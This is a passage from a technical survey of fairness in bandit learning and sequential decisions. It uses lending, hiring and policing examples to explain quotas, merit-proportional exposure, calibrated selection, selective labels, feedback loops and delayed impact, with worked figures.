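Any finite period of neglect is compatible with this. The method keeps a *virtual queue* Qᵢ for each arm, which records what the decision maker owes it. The debt rises by rᵢ in every round, falls by 1 whenever the arm is selected and never drops below zero. The algorithm picks the arms with the highest values of

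Qᵢ + η · (upper confidence bound for arm i)

where η sets how much reward counts relative to debt. (Li and colleagues also allow a known weight for each arm, taken here as 1.)

Suppose the lender uses this method with η = 100 and already knows the brokers' averages. Broker 1's estimate is 0.3 above broker 3's, so broker 3 gets nothing until the debt passes 30 enquiries, which takes 150 rounds at a 20 per cent quota. After that, broker 3 receives about 20 per cent of enquiries but stays about 30 behind permanently. This shortfall has less and less effect on the long-run average as the total number of enquiries grows. With η = 1,000, the wait would be 1,500 rounds and the permanent shortfall about 300.

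A large η helps the lender by lowering the bound on regret. Li and colleagues bound the average regret per round by N/(2η), where N is the number of arms, plus a learning term of order √(log T / T). In their simulation with three arms and up to two selections per round, setting η to 1,000 brought regret close to zero, but after 10,000 rounds the weakest arm was still short of its 50 per cent quota.

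Their model also allows arms to be unavailable in some rounds, as when a crowd worker is busy. Patil and colleagues state that their stronger guarantee holds in this setting, but it would need some allowance for absence. With a 20 per cent quota and no slack, no algorithm can prevent a broker who is away for the first five enquiries from being one enquiry short of the quota.

*On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (Wu and Li, 2025) addresses long gaps between selections. Wu and Li add a third term to the score, the number of rounds since the arm last received a reward, so an arm's priority keeps rising while it waits, even if it is ahead of its quota. They also set each round's target slightly above the quota so that the algorithm makes up early shortfalls. With suitable settings, the cumulative shortfall disappears after a certain number of rounds. Their bound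 on waiting applies to the average over time, not to any single wait.

### Guarantees of revenue instead of selections

Wu and Li set their quotas in average reward, so a worse broker needs more enquiries to meet the same quota. To guarantee every broker an average of 0.1 units per enquiry the lender receives, the lender has to send 20 per cent of enquiries to broker 2 and 25 per cent to broker 3, where each enquiry is worth less. The variant in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) guarantees each party a fixed fraction of the best reward it could have had.

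If enquiries differ, the lender can often meet a revenue guarantee with little loss by choosing which ones each broker gets. Suppose half the enquiries are for mortgages and half for business loans. Broker A earns 1 unit on either, while broker B earns 0.9 on a mortgage and 0.4 on a business loan. B is guaranteed 0.18 units per enquiry overall, or 180 units over 1,000 enquiries. The lender can meet this guarantee by sending B 200 mortgage enquiries, which loses 20 units compared with sending every enquiry to A. Using only business loans would take 450 enquiries and lose 270 units.

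Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, showed that differences between enquiries also make it necessary to explore beyond what quotas require. When all enquiries are alike, a revenue guarantee makes the lender use every broker regularly, so it gathers data on all of them without extra exploration. With more than two brokers and more than one kind of enquiry, the best policy always leaves at least one broker unused for some kind of enquiry, and the lender has to spend rounds checking that this is right.

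They proposed two algorithms that each solve a linear program in every round. One uses optimistic estimates throughout and keeps regret to order log² T, but its shortfalls on the guarantees can grow as √T. The other uses pessimistic estimates for the guarantees, which reverses the two rates. They also proved that, in one problem, no algorithm can keep the sum of regret and shortfalls below order √T for every nearby set of rewards. They count only shortfalls, so a policy that repeatedly breaks its guarantee to a broker cannot make up for it with better months later.

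### Exposure in proportion to merit

A quota ignores how good an arm is, apart from the best one. Broker 2 is better than broker 3, yet both end up with 20 per cent. Wang and colleagues instead give every arm a share of *exposure*, meaning its probability of selection in each round, that is proportional to its merit:

π*(a) = f(μ(a)) / Σ f(μ(b)), with the sum over all arms b

The *merit function* f turns an average reward into a positive number. If merit is equal to average reward, the three brokers get 43.8, 31.2 and 25 per cent of selections, and the lender earns about 563 units per 1,000 enquiries. If merit is the square of average reward, the shares are 54.4, 27.8 and 17.8 per cent, and the lender earns 591. A steep enough function gives nearly all selections to the broker with the highest average reward. Whoever chooses f therefore decides most of the question of fairness before any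 learning starts.

The lender cannot know the right shares at first, so Wang and colleagues track two totals. *Reward regret* is the reward lost compared with the fair policy π*. *Fairness regret* is the sum over all rounds and arms of |π*(a) − πₜ(a)|, where πₜ(a) is the probability the lender uses in round t. Neither total is enough alone. If merit is average reward, sending all 1,000 enquiries to broker 1 gives a reward regret of about −137, which means more reward than under π*, but a fairness regret of 1,125.

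One of their algorithms adapts Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible average reward for each arm from the decision maker's current beliefs, computes the proportional shares as if these averages were true, and picks an arm at random according to those shares. The other uses confidence intervals to find plausible averages and chooses the combination that would give the most reward under proportional shares. For K arms, both keep reward regret to order √(KT) and fairness regret to order L√(KT)/γ, ignoring logarithmic factors, though the bounds for Thompson sampling hold on average over the prior beliefs.

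Here γ is the lowest merit an arm can have, and L limits how fast merit can change with average reward. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose T = 10,000 and rewards vary widely, so the lender can estimate an average only to within about 0.01. If f is so steep that a difference of 0.01 moves merit from 1 to 2, two brokers whose averages differ by that much should get one third and two thirds of the enquiries, but the lender cannot reliably tell which should get the larger share. The same problem arises with a gentle f if merits can be as low as 0.01 and 0.02, because the shares depend on their ratio. Wang and colleagues proved that if the permitted steepness grows as √T, or the minimum merit falls as 1/√T, every algorithm has a fairness regret of at least 0.015T on some problem.

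Newer work defines merit and exposure for arms that are selected together. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) covers teams of K workers where the platform sees only the team's total result. It measures merit by a version of the Shapley value, a member's average contribution across possible teams. The platform may test smaller teams to learn this value, so the fairness regret compares shares of the available places to keep small teams from making unfairness look smaller.

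Creators who appear equally often can still get unequal exposure if one always appears after a star. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) proposes a short opening phase that shows creators in ordered pairs, so that each creator appears both before and after every other. With 10 creators there are 90 such pairs, and the phase needs at least 90 users. Any recommendation algorithm can take over afterwards, and fairness is then likely, but not guaranteed, to last. A creator can also get plenty of exposure but little engagement. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) distinguishes equal exposure from equal impact, which concerns the engagement that creators get.

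A rule can also combine quotas with proportional shares. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) guarantees each group of arms a minimum share at all times and divides selections within the group by merit, so one member can't take the group's whole quota. But none of these rules deals with a broker who registers twice. If broker 3 registered twice under proportional shares, its two accounts would together get 40 per cent of enquiries instead of 25.

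### Choosing each option as often as it would turn out best

*Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017) derives the arms' shares from their full reward distributions instead of a chosen merit function. A policy is *calibrated* if it selects each arm with the probability that this arm would give the highest reward in that round, with ties broken at random. In the paper's example, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, while arm 2 gives 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Arm 1 has the higher average reward, 1.0 against 0.8, so merit fairness would allow a policy to select it in every round. A calibrated policy would select arm 2 in 40 per cent of rounds, matching its chance of giving the higher reward.

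Calibration determines how often arm 2 deserves to be picked, but the decision maker does not know in which rounds arm 2 will do better. It therefore picks arm 2 in a random 40 per cent of rounds and earns 0.92 per round instead of 1.

The algorithm first picks arms uniformly at random until it has enough data on each. It then draws a plausible reward distribution for every arm, draws one reward from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Liu and colleagues define fairness regret by counting only the amounts by which arms fall short of their calibrated chances. For k arms with rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that this regret is of order (kT)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Arms with similar reward distributions also get similar chances of being picked, within a tolerance that depends on the length of the first phase.

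The table shows each rule's results for the three brokers over 1,000 enquiries. All rows except UCB1 assume that the lender knows the averages, and the figures are rounded.

| Rule | Broker 1 | Broker 2 | Broker 3 | Units earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best broker | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| UCB1 without quotas | 800 | 126 | 74 | 653 |
| Quotas of 20 per cent | 600 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Calibrated selection | 462 | 302 | 237 | 569 |
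| Exposure proportional to average reward | 438 | 312 | 250 | 563 |

Calibrated selection is close to proportional exposure but is not a special case of it, contrary to Wang and colleagues' description. Under proportional exposure, the ratio between two brokers' shares never depends on which other brokers are present. Under calibration, brokers 1 and 2 would split enquiries 60 to 40 if they were alone, a ratio of 1.50, but adding broker 3 raises the ratio to 1.53.

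### Recipients who stay and people who arrive once

A quota protects the brokers, who can make up later for enquiries they missed earlier. It harms some of the customers who send the enquiries, because each customer arrives only once. Under the 20 per cent quotas, 400 customers in 1,000 deal with a weaker broker, and about 100 fewer of them get a sound loan. In *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation* (2025), users also arrive one by one, while the target shares belong to groups of producers. If the arms are medical treatments, which have no interest in being chosen, a quota protects nobody and goes against the interests of the patients who receive the worse treatment.

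Sharing selections among the arms can benefit people who arrive only once when each arm stands for a group and selection is good for the person selected. Liu and colleagues give the example of an employer hiring from several groups. Patil and colleagues cite the US government's suit against Facebook over housing advertisements, and suggest guaranteeing women and men a minimum share of the displays. Such a quota guarantees only the group's total. Under Fair-Learn, a candidate from group 2 who applies in round 4, just after the group has caught up with its quota, may have no chance of being selected, and doesn't benefit when another member is selected in round 7.

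A rule about probabilities does more than a guaranteed count for a candidate who applies only once, because it gives them a chance in the round in which they apply. An earlier method for news feeds sets a minimum probability for each option in every round. Patil and colleagues criticise it because it delivers the promised share only in expectation, which is a weaker promise to a broker than a guaranteed count. Proportional exposure and calibrated selection also give every group's candidate a chance in each round, once the estimates are good. But without a file on each individual, that chance depends on how the group has performed, so the strongest and weakest candidates from the same group have the same chance.

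## How past decisions shape later data and later applicants

A group's track record depends partly on which of its members a lender has approved. Under one-sided feedback, a rule can look fair on the lender's records but be unfair to applicants. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups have applied, and 800 in each group would repay. Of those 800, the old rule approved 640 in group A but only 200 in group B. The lender now uses its repayment records to check a new rule.

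| People who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| On record (the old rule approved them) | 640 | 200 |
| New rule approves, among those on record | 576 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Not on record (the old rule declined them) | 160 | 600 |
| New rule approves, among those not on record | 64 (40%) | 60 (10%) |
| New rule approves, among all 800 | 640 (80%) | 240 (30%) |

The new rule satisfies equal opportunity exactly on the lender's records, but among all good borrowers it approves 80 per cent of those in group A and 30 per cent of those in group B. This can happen when the old rule approved only the members of group B with excellent files, because the new rule will approve most of them too.

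Checking a rule only on the people it has approved is even less useful. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that equal opportunity then always appears perfect, since 100 per cent of the good borrowers in that sample got a loan. Filling in the missing outcomes with assumptions can also go wrong. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe two common shortcuts in hiring software: predicting whether a recruiter would interview someone, and treating everyone who never got an interview as a poor candidate. Both count a recruiter's past decision as evidence of the applicant's quality.

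### Approving everyone first

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, have the lender approve everyone for a while before it refuses anyone. They assume that applicants come independently from one fixed but unknown population, since guarantees of this kind can fail when the order of arrival is arbitrary. In each round the lender uses a policy π, which may choose at random among a set of candidate rules. If FPR_A(π) is the chance that π approves a member of group A who would default, every round's policy must satisfy

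|FPR_A(π) − FPR_B(π)| ≤ γ

The rates refer to the whole population, including people the lender will never approve. The condition must hold in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Bechavod and colleagues call this condition equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues used that name for equal approval rates among people who would repay, and the results of Bechavod and colleagues cover that version too.

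A per-round constraint is hardest to meet at the start, when the lender knows nothing about the population. But approving everyone makes both false positive rates exactly 1, so the gap is zero whatever the population looks like. It also reveals every applicant's outcome. Declining everyone would be just as fair and would teach the lender nothing. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

1. Approve the first T₀ applicants and record who repays.
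2. From these records, estimate both groups' false positive rates under every candidate rule. Keep the policies whose estimated gap is at most γ plus a small allowance, and let a contextual bandit algorithm choose among them for the remaining rounds.

Each policy in the second phase mixes at most two rules, which is enough because there is only one constraint. For example, if one rule's false positive rate is 0.10 higher in group A and another's is 0.05 higher in group B, the lender can equalize the rates by using the first rule with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

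The length of the first phase determines the trade-off between regret and fairness. With n outcomes, the lender can estimate a rate to within about 1/√n, so T^(2α) rounds of approving everyone leave an uncertainty of about T^(−α). Each of those rounds may cost a mistake. The regret against the best γ-fair policy is therefore of order T^(2α), and the lender's own policies may exceed the permitted gap γ by a slack of order T^(−α). Bechavod and colleagues prove this for any α from 1/4 to 1/2. A shorter first phase would not reduce the order of the regret, because the bandit algorithm has a regret of about √T anyway. For T = 10,000, before constants and logarithms, the trade-off looks like this:

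| α | Regret, T^(2α) | Slack, T^(−α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | about 464 | about 0.046 |
| 1/2 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

At α = 1/3 the lender does not need the bandit algorithm. It can get the same rates by approving everyone for about 464 rounds, then picking the policy that looks best among the fair ones and keeping it. Learning in the second phase matters when the first phase is short. After only 100 approvals, the policy that looks best might make about 0.10 more mistakes per round than the true best, or roughly 1,000 more over the run.

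The figures in the table are optimistic for a real lender. The theorem for α = 1/4 multiplies the slack by √ln(N/δ), where N is the number of candidate rules. With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.01, this factor is 3.4, so the slack is 0.34 instead of 0.10. The proof also assumes that the defaulters in each group make up a substantial share of all applicants. If a fifth of applicants are from group B and a tenth of group B's applicants default, the first 100 approvals will include about two of its defaulters, which is too few to estimate a false positive rate.

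The trade-off cannot be improved. Bechavod and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose gap stays within T^(−α) can have regret of order T^(2α) against the best exactly fair policy. They construct two nearly identical populations and two accurate rules, only one of which is fair. Telling the populations apart takes on the order of 1/γ² rounds, or 400 for γ = 0.05. Until then, the lender has to rely heavily on approving or declining everyone, which produces mistakes at a constant rate. The proof covers gaps of at most 1/16, so it applies to the second row of the table but not the first.

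Even so, the constraint slows learning little compared with merit fairness, which can require exponentially many rounds for some simple rules. Bechavod and colleagues also don't need to assume anything about how files predict repayment, because their constraint limits only group averages. The main obstacle is the first phase. A company that makes very small loans might approve its first 464 applicants, but a parole board could hardly release its first 464 prisoners, and the theorem does not address who would bear the resulting losses.

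### Patrols that follow their own records

Police find unreported crime only where they patrol, so software that sends patrols to places with many recorded incidents affects its own future data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains one ball for every recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the area it stands for and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

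The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime. If a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either area, the share of patrols going to area A settles at a random level whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The police therefore never learn that the areas are alike. If the chance is 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in area B, about 48 per cent of patrols should go to area A, but in the long run all of them go to area B.

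However, this long-run result can take a very long time to appear. In a rough calculation from the same model, if both areas start with 100 recorded incidents, area A still gets about 30 per cent of patrols by the time area B has a million recorded incidents. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the records will mislead more strongly than the claim that a real city would soon abandon one area.

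Residents also report crimes, and those reports do not depend on patrols. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate, area A receives 46.4 per cent of patrols under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, close to the correct 47.6 per cent. Accurate reports therefore remove most of the error in this example. The error grows with the difference between the areas and with the weight on discovered incidents.

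Researchers in 2017 simulated police patrols using data on drug crime in Oakland. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and estimates of drug use implied that the first should get 56.7 per cent of patrols. When the urn model was updated only with incidents that patrols discovered, it eventually sent all patrols to the first area. The researchers then simulated PredPol, a commercial system that predicts crime from past incidents. Its predictions varied widely from run to run without settling at the correct ratio, and it still seemed prone to the feedback loop when the data included many reported incidents.

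One way to correct crime data for uneven patrols is to discard a share of each area's discovered incidents equal to its share of patrols. Suppose areas A and B both have a 10 per cent crime rate, and area A gets 90 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 days the police find about 90 crimes in area A and 10 in area B. If they drop 90 per cent of the records from area A and 10 per cent of those from area B, nine remain for each. The correction changes only the software's input data, so a city could apply it to a product whose inner workings are secret. In simulations, the corrected predictions varied around the right ratio.

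This correction works only if every area keeps getting some patrols, because an area that officers never visit has no patrol records to reweight. It also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is noisy and skewed, and that the correction might fail if discovered and reported incidents do not track true crime rates.

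### Exploration in hiring and lending

Exploration can break the data loop by collecting outcomes for people the old rule would have rejected. Li and colleagues tested this on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs, and about 10 per cent of its interviews led to a hire.

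Two hiring algorithms, both trained on applications from 2016 and 2017, each chose whom to interview from January 2018 to April 2019. Both were retrained on new outcomes after every 100 applicants. The supervised algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm, a version of UCB (upper confidence bound), ranked applicants by the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance, which gave a bonus to applicants unlike those in its data. Each algorithm selected as many people per month as the recruiters had.

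| Who selected | Black or Hispanic | Women | Later hired (estimate for the algorithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both algorithms roughly tripled the hiring rate among the people selected, but the exploring algorithm raised Black and Hispanic applicants' chances while the supervised algorithm lowered them. Retraining the supervised algorithm did not help these applicants, because its new data covered only the kinds of people it already tended to select. The exploring algorithm produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised one. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have selected weaker candidates in the early months.

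Li and colleagues estimated the algorithms' hiring rates. When an algorithm selected an applicant who was never interviewed, they inferred the outcome from similar applicants who were. These estimates would be too high if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data do not show. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden weaknesses, the few applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not.

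Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants but 24.3 per cent of those the algorithm selected, partly because of how the test worked. The algorithm could learn only from the people it selected whom the company had actually interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, it had only five outcomes to learn from, so its estimates for theatre graduates stayed uncertain and it kept giving them a large exploration bonus. In live use it would learn faster, and the bonuses would shrink sooner. Li and colleagues note that gains from these bonuses will not last if the applicants who benefit turn out to be weaker.

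The bonus rewards unusual applications, which makes it an unreliable substitute for a fairness constraint. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24 to 14 per cent, while the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 per cent. With ethnicity hidden, Asian applicants no longer shared a very common feature, and their education and work histories looked more distinctive. Merit fairness would forbid such bonuses. The algorithm also predicts the company's own hiring decisions, so any bias in its interviews would carry over. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a model to predict job performance.

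Lee and colleagues tested a more selective form of exploration in a simulation of lending over ten quarters. The lender decides clear cases as usual and explores only among the rest. In one version, it explores among people whose confidence interval includes the approval threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 65 per cent chance of repayment. An applicant from a well-documented group with a prediction of 58 per cent, give or take 3 points, is refused. An applicant from a group with little data, at 55 per cent, give or take 15 points, could get a loan because their true chance of repayment might be above the threshold.

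They compared this with picking people at random from the uncertain range, with favouring those more likely to repay, and with a model that scores refusals by their expected outcome. On biased data, taking uncertainty into account could improve measures of group fairness without reducing the lender's utility. On unbiased data, all the methods performed about equally well. However, the simulated lender saw everyone's outcome in the first quarter, which a real lender could do only by approving everyone for three months.

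### When decisions change the applicants

A loan can also affect the borrower's chances of getting credit later. Someone who repays builds a credit history, while someone who defaults may find it harder to borrow for years. A rule that is fair to current applicants may therefore affect how well their group qualifies in the future.

In 2021, Tang, Ho and Liu, in *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, modelled this with groups as arms. In each round the decision maker sets the share pₖ of its resources that goes to each group k. The average reward from a group depends on the shares it has received so far, with recent ones counting more:

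fₖ(t) = Σₛ pₖ(s) γ^(t−s) / Σₛ γ^(t−s)

Here s runs from 1 to t, and γ < 1 determines how slowly the influence of past decisions fades. The decision maker does not know how rewards depend on fₖ.

Ordinary bandit algorithms fail in this setting. Suppose there are two groups, and the reward per unit of resources given to group k depends only on its current share pₖ. The reward is 1/(1 + pₖ), so it falls as the group receives more. Giving everything to one group earns 1/2 per round, while an even split earns 2/3. An algorithm that picks one group at a time only receives rewards of 1/2, so it cannot learn that splitting is better. Over 10,000 rounds, it earns about 1,667 units less than an even split would.

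Tang and colleagues solve this by holding each split for a block of rounds. The early rounds of a block still reflect previous decisions, so the algorithm ignores their results and learns from the rest. If γ = 0.8 and a group's share has long been 0.2, ten rounds at 0.5 bring the weighted average to within about 0.03 of 0.5. For K groups and T rounds, the regret is of order KT^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm can achieve a better order. With two groups and 10,000 rounds, KT^(2/3) is about 930.

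The benchmark is the best fixed split, so the theorem does not cover plans that first invest in a group and later treat everyone alike. It also does not address fairness, because this version of the work maximises only reward. In one of its examples, patrols reduce crime and the police department earns a reward for every crime it catches. The split with the highest reward may then leave enough crime to keep the number of catches high, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a police department might have other goals.

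An earlier version, *Fair Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2020), included a fairness constraint that required some measure of each group's status to stay within τ of every other group's in every round, with an auditor supplying noisy readings. The paper then replaced this constraint with a weighted term in the objective. The regret bound is the same, but a large enough reward can make up for a gap wider than τ. Low regret therefore does not guarantee that the original constraint holds in any round.

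### The price of fairness now and later

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) follows individual credit scores instead of group averages. Repayment raises a borrower's score, default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. For example, a repaid loan might earn the lender 1 unit and raise the borrower's score by 10 points, while a default might lose the lender 4 units and lower the score by 20 points.

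| Chance of repaying | Lender's expected result | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +7 |
| 70% | −0.5 | +1 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −5 |

A lender that considers only the current round approves people like the first borrower. Lending to people like the second loses money at first but improves their scores, so Jabbari and Wang call them investment candidates. Lending to people like the third harms both lender and borrower. Demographic parity can therefore backfire if the lender equalizes approval rates by lending to many people like the third borrower in the poorer group, because that group's scores then fall further behind. Liu, Dean and colleagues showed in 2018 that repeated use of such constraints can widen the gap between groups.

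Jabbari and Wang therefore apply the fairness condition to scores. A policy is α-fair if the groups' average scores differ by at most α after the decisions. (This α is unrelated to the exponent α used by Bechavod and colleagues.) They define the price of fairness as the share of the best possible profit that the lender loses in the worst case. In a single round this price is at least 1 − O(α), so it approaches 100 per cent as α shrinks, even if the two groups are almost identical.

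Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are alike except that group A includes ten good risks, and nobody else is worth lending to or would gain from a loan. Lending to those ten raises group A's average and widens the gap between the groups. If α, the largest gap allowed, equals the present gap, and the lender makes no loans that would hurt both itself and the borrower, it must refuse all ten. The lender then loses its entire profit, though that is only the profit on ten loans, and group B gains nothing.

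Over many rounds, the lender can keep approving everyone whose score is likely to rise, including investment candidates. Their scores drift up towards the maximum in both groups, the gap between the groups narrows, and the early losses matter less and less. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price of fairness then becomes small or disappears, but only under strong conditions.

In one version, scores change after every loan and the lender continues only with people who have repaid so far. The proof requires almost everyone who gets a loan to repay. With scores up to 100 and a gap parameter of 10, at most 1 per cent may default, even if the condition's unspecified large constant is only 10. The borrower who repays 70 per cent of the time is far outside this range. In the other version, the lender makes many loans to each person before the score changes. If a repayment adds 3 points and a default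 subtracts 1, a horizon of 100 rounds requires about 92 loans per person in each round. Both versions also require α to be large enough to allow for the low scores of people who never qualify for a loan, so the theorems provide no guarantee for those people.

The simulation results are more encouraging than the theorems. The simulation covered a million artificial borrowers over 100 rounds, with repayment probabilities that did not meet one of the theorems' main conditions. The investment policy still narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised profit in every round. However, a lender would have to be able to absorb the early losses, and its borrowers would have to return after their scores improved.

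### Long-run fairness when outcomes are missing

The lenders in that model know everyone's chance of repaying. Valdrighi and colleagues drop this assumption and combine one-sided feedback with applicants who change. Their lender predicts the outcomes of the people it rejects and uses the predictions to measure fairness. Suppose it wants to know the gap between the shares of each group who would repay. If r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among its rejected members,

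measured gap = true gap + r_A ε_A − r_B ε_B

Suppose 70 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B would repay a loan, and a lender rejects 30 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B. The lender can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it uses predictions for them. If those predictions are right for A but 10 percentage points too high for B, the measured gap in repayment rates is 4 points instead of 10. An algorithm designed to reduce the measured gap may do so by making its predictions less accurate.

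The true gap stays below a limit ω if the measured gap and the possible error from predictions are each below ω/2. The lender can reduce the error by predicting better or by rejecting fewer people in the group where its predictions are poor. It estimates the error among rejected people from people it accepted earlier, giving more weight to those who most resemble the rejected. This requires overlap, meaning that everyone the lender might now reject had some chance of acceptance before.

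The resulting algorithm, SELLF, uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error learning that takes later effects into account. One penalty applies when the measured gap is too wide. Another applies when the people it rejects are too unlike those it has accepted, which pushes it to explore. In a lending simulation, applicants had scores from 1 to 10 that rose by one after repayment and fell by one after default. The gap in approval rates among good borrowers was 0.38 when the lender only maximised profit. It was between 0.30 and 0.41 with three existing methods that measured fairness only on accepted people, and 0.03 with SELLF.

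Profit also fell, from about 625 units to 246. An existing method that was given every true outcome did no better, with a gap of 0.05 and a profit of 157. In a simulation of school admissions based on a Brazilian exam, no method reached the target of 0.05, and SELLF ended at 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the profit-maximising method. All the algorithms trained for 500,000 simulated steps, and a lender could not make that many trial decisions about real people. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that future versions should learn from historical records instead.

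### What these models assume about how people respond

Both models of credit scores assume that a refused applicant comes back with the same score and the same chance of repaying. But a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or stop applying. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 good borrowers who apply every year, the lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, and half of those it refuses each year never return. After five years, about 328 borrowers are left in group A and 168 in group B. The approval rates have not changed, but the lender now collects about 197 outcomes a year from group A and 67 from group B, so the population loop has made the data loop worse.

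The models also keep some relationship fixed so that there is something to learn. Jabbari and Wang, like Valdrighi and colleagues, assume that applicants with the same file always have the same chance of repaying, even if the economy changes. Tang and colleagues allow almost any response to the policy, as long as it is smooth and settles quickly once the decision maker stops changing the policy. A group that takes a generation to recover from exclusion would not meet this condition over any period a lender could plan for.

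Small errors in the assumed response can reverse the advice. In the example with three borrowers, the borrower who repays 70 per cent of the time gains a point on average, so lending to people like that is an investment in their group. If a default lowered the score by 40 points instead of 20, the same borrower would lose 5 points on average, and the investment policy would harm the people it was meant to help. The lender cannot measure the response from its borrowers' scores alone, because it also needs to know how those scores would have changed without the loan. It needs to compare similar people whom it approved and refused at random.

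## Equal error rates when the order of arrival is arbitrary

A lender can combine several scoring rules already checked for fairness, adjusting how much it relies on each as results come in. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, asked whether the combined process stays fair. They call a predictor *fair in isolation* if its error rate is the same in every group. A learner that combines only such predictors is *fair in composition* if its own expected error rates over the whole run differ between groups by at most a small α. A few bad decisions at the start therefore do little harm. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed more generally that combining individually fair classifiers can produce an unfair system, and that a fair system can be made up of classifiers that seem unfair.

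If applicants arrive at random from one population, the problem is easy. The lender finds the best of d predictors after on the order of log d rounds and follows it from then on, so its decisions are as fair as that predictor's. Even per-round equal opportunity is possible in this case, though it has a drawback. The problem becomes hard when the mix of applicants changes during the run.

### How two fair predictors make an unfair lender

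Blum and colleagues' example uses only two groups and two predictors. Suppose 800 people apply for loans, half from group A and half from group B. One predictor, *refuse-all*, declines everybody, so in both groups it misses every good borrower and approves no defaulter. The other, the *scorer*, is wrong about slightly more than 25 per cent of applicants in each group, both among those who would repay and among those who would default. Both predictors satisfy equalized odds exactly. The lender has full feedback and ignores group membership.

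| Rounds | Group A | Group B | Mistakes of refuse-all | Mistakes of the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | 100 would repay, 100 would default | 200 would default | 100 | just over 100 |
| 401–800 | 100 would repay, 100 would default | 200 would repay | 300 | just over 100 |

Over the whole run, each group has 200 good borrowers and 200 defaulters, so the groups differ only in the order their members arrive.

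In the first half, refuse-all is slightly more accurate than the scorer, so a lender with low regret follows it and misses all 100 good borrowers in group A. Group B has no good borrowers in this half. In the second half, refuse-all makes three times as many mistakes as the scorer, so the lender switches to the scorer and misses 25 of the remaining 100 good borrowers in group A and 50 of the 200 in group B. In total, the lender misses 125 of 200 good borrowers in group A (62.5 per cent) and 50 of 200 in group B (25 per cent).

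The lender could have avoided this by using the scorer from the start, with hardly any more mistakes. But in round 1 it does not know what the second half will be like, and Blum and colleagues let that depend on the lender's method. If the method would give the scorer more than a little weight in the first half, everybody in the second half defaults, and refuse-all finishes with only 100 mistakes. If the scorer errs 26 per cent of the time, following it through the first half means 104 expected mistakes. The excess of four grows in proportion to the length of the run, which low regret does not allow. A method with low regret in both possible futures must therefore follow refuse-all in the first half.

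The lender must also switch in the second half. By then it has made at least 100 mistakes, and the scorer will finish with just over 200. Each further round with refuse-all adds about half a mistake to the lender's total relative to the scorer's, so the lender can use refuse-all in only a vanishing share of these rounds. As the scorer's error rate approaches 25 per cent from above, the gap between the groups approaches 3/8, or 37.5 percentage points.

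The theorem covers every low-regret method that ignores group membership, but it applies to long runs. For 800 applicants and two predictors, the earlier bound for Hedge allows about 47 extra mistakes, so a lender could use the scorer for every applicant and stay well within that bound.

### When the lender can see the group

Keeping a separate record for each group would help in this example. Refuse-all is wrong about half of group A from the beginning, so the lender would soon use the scorer there. Blum and colleagues proved that separate records do not help in general, but their second example relies on harsher conditions. Group A must be a minority with a share b below 0.49, it must include few good borrowers, and outcomes must react to the probabilities the lender is currently using.

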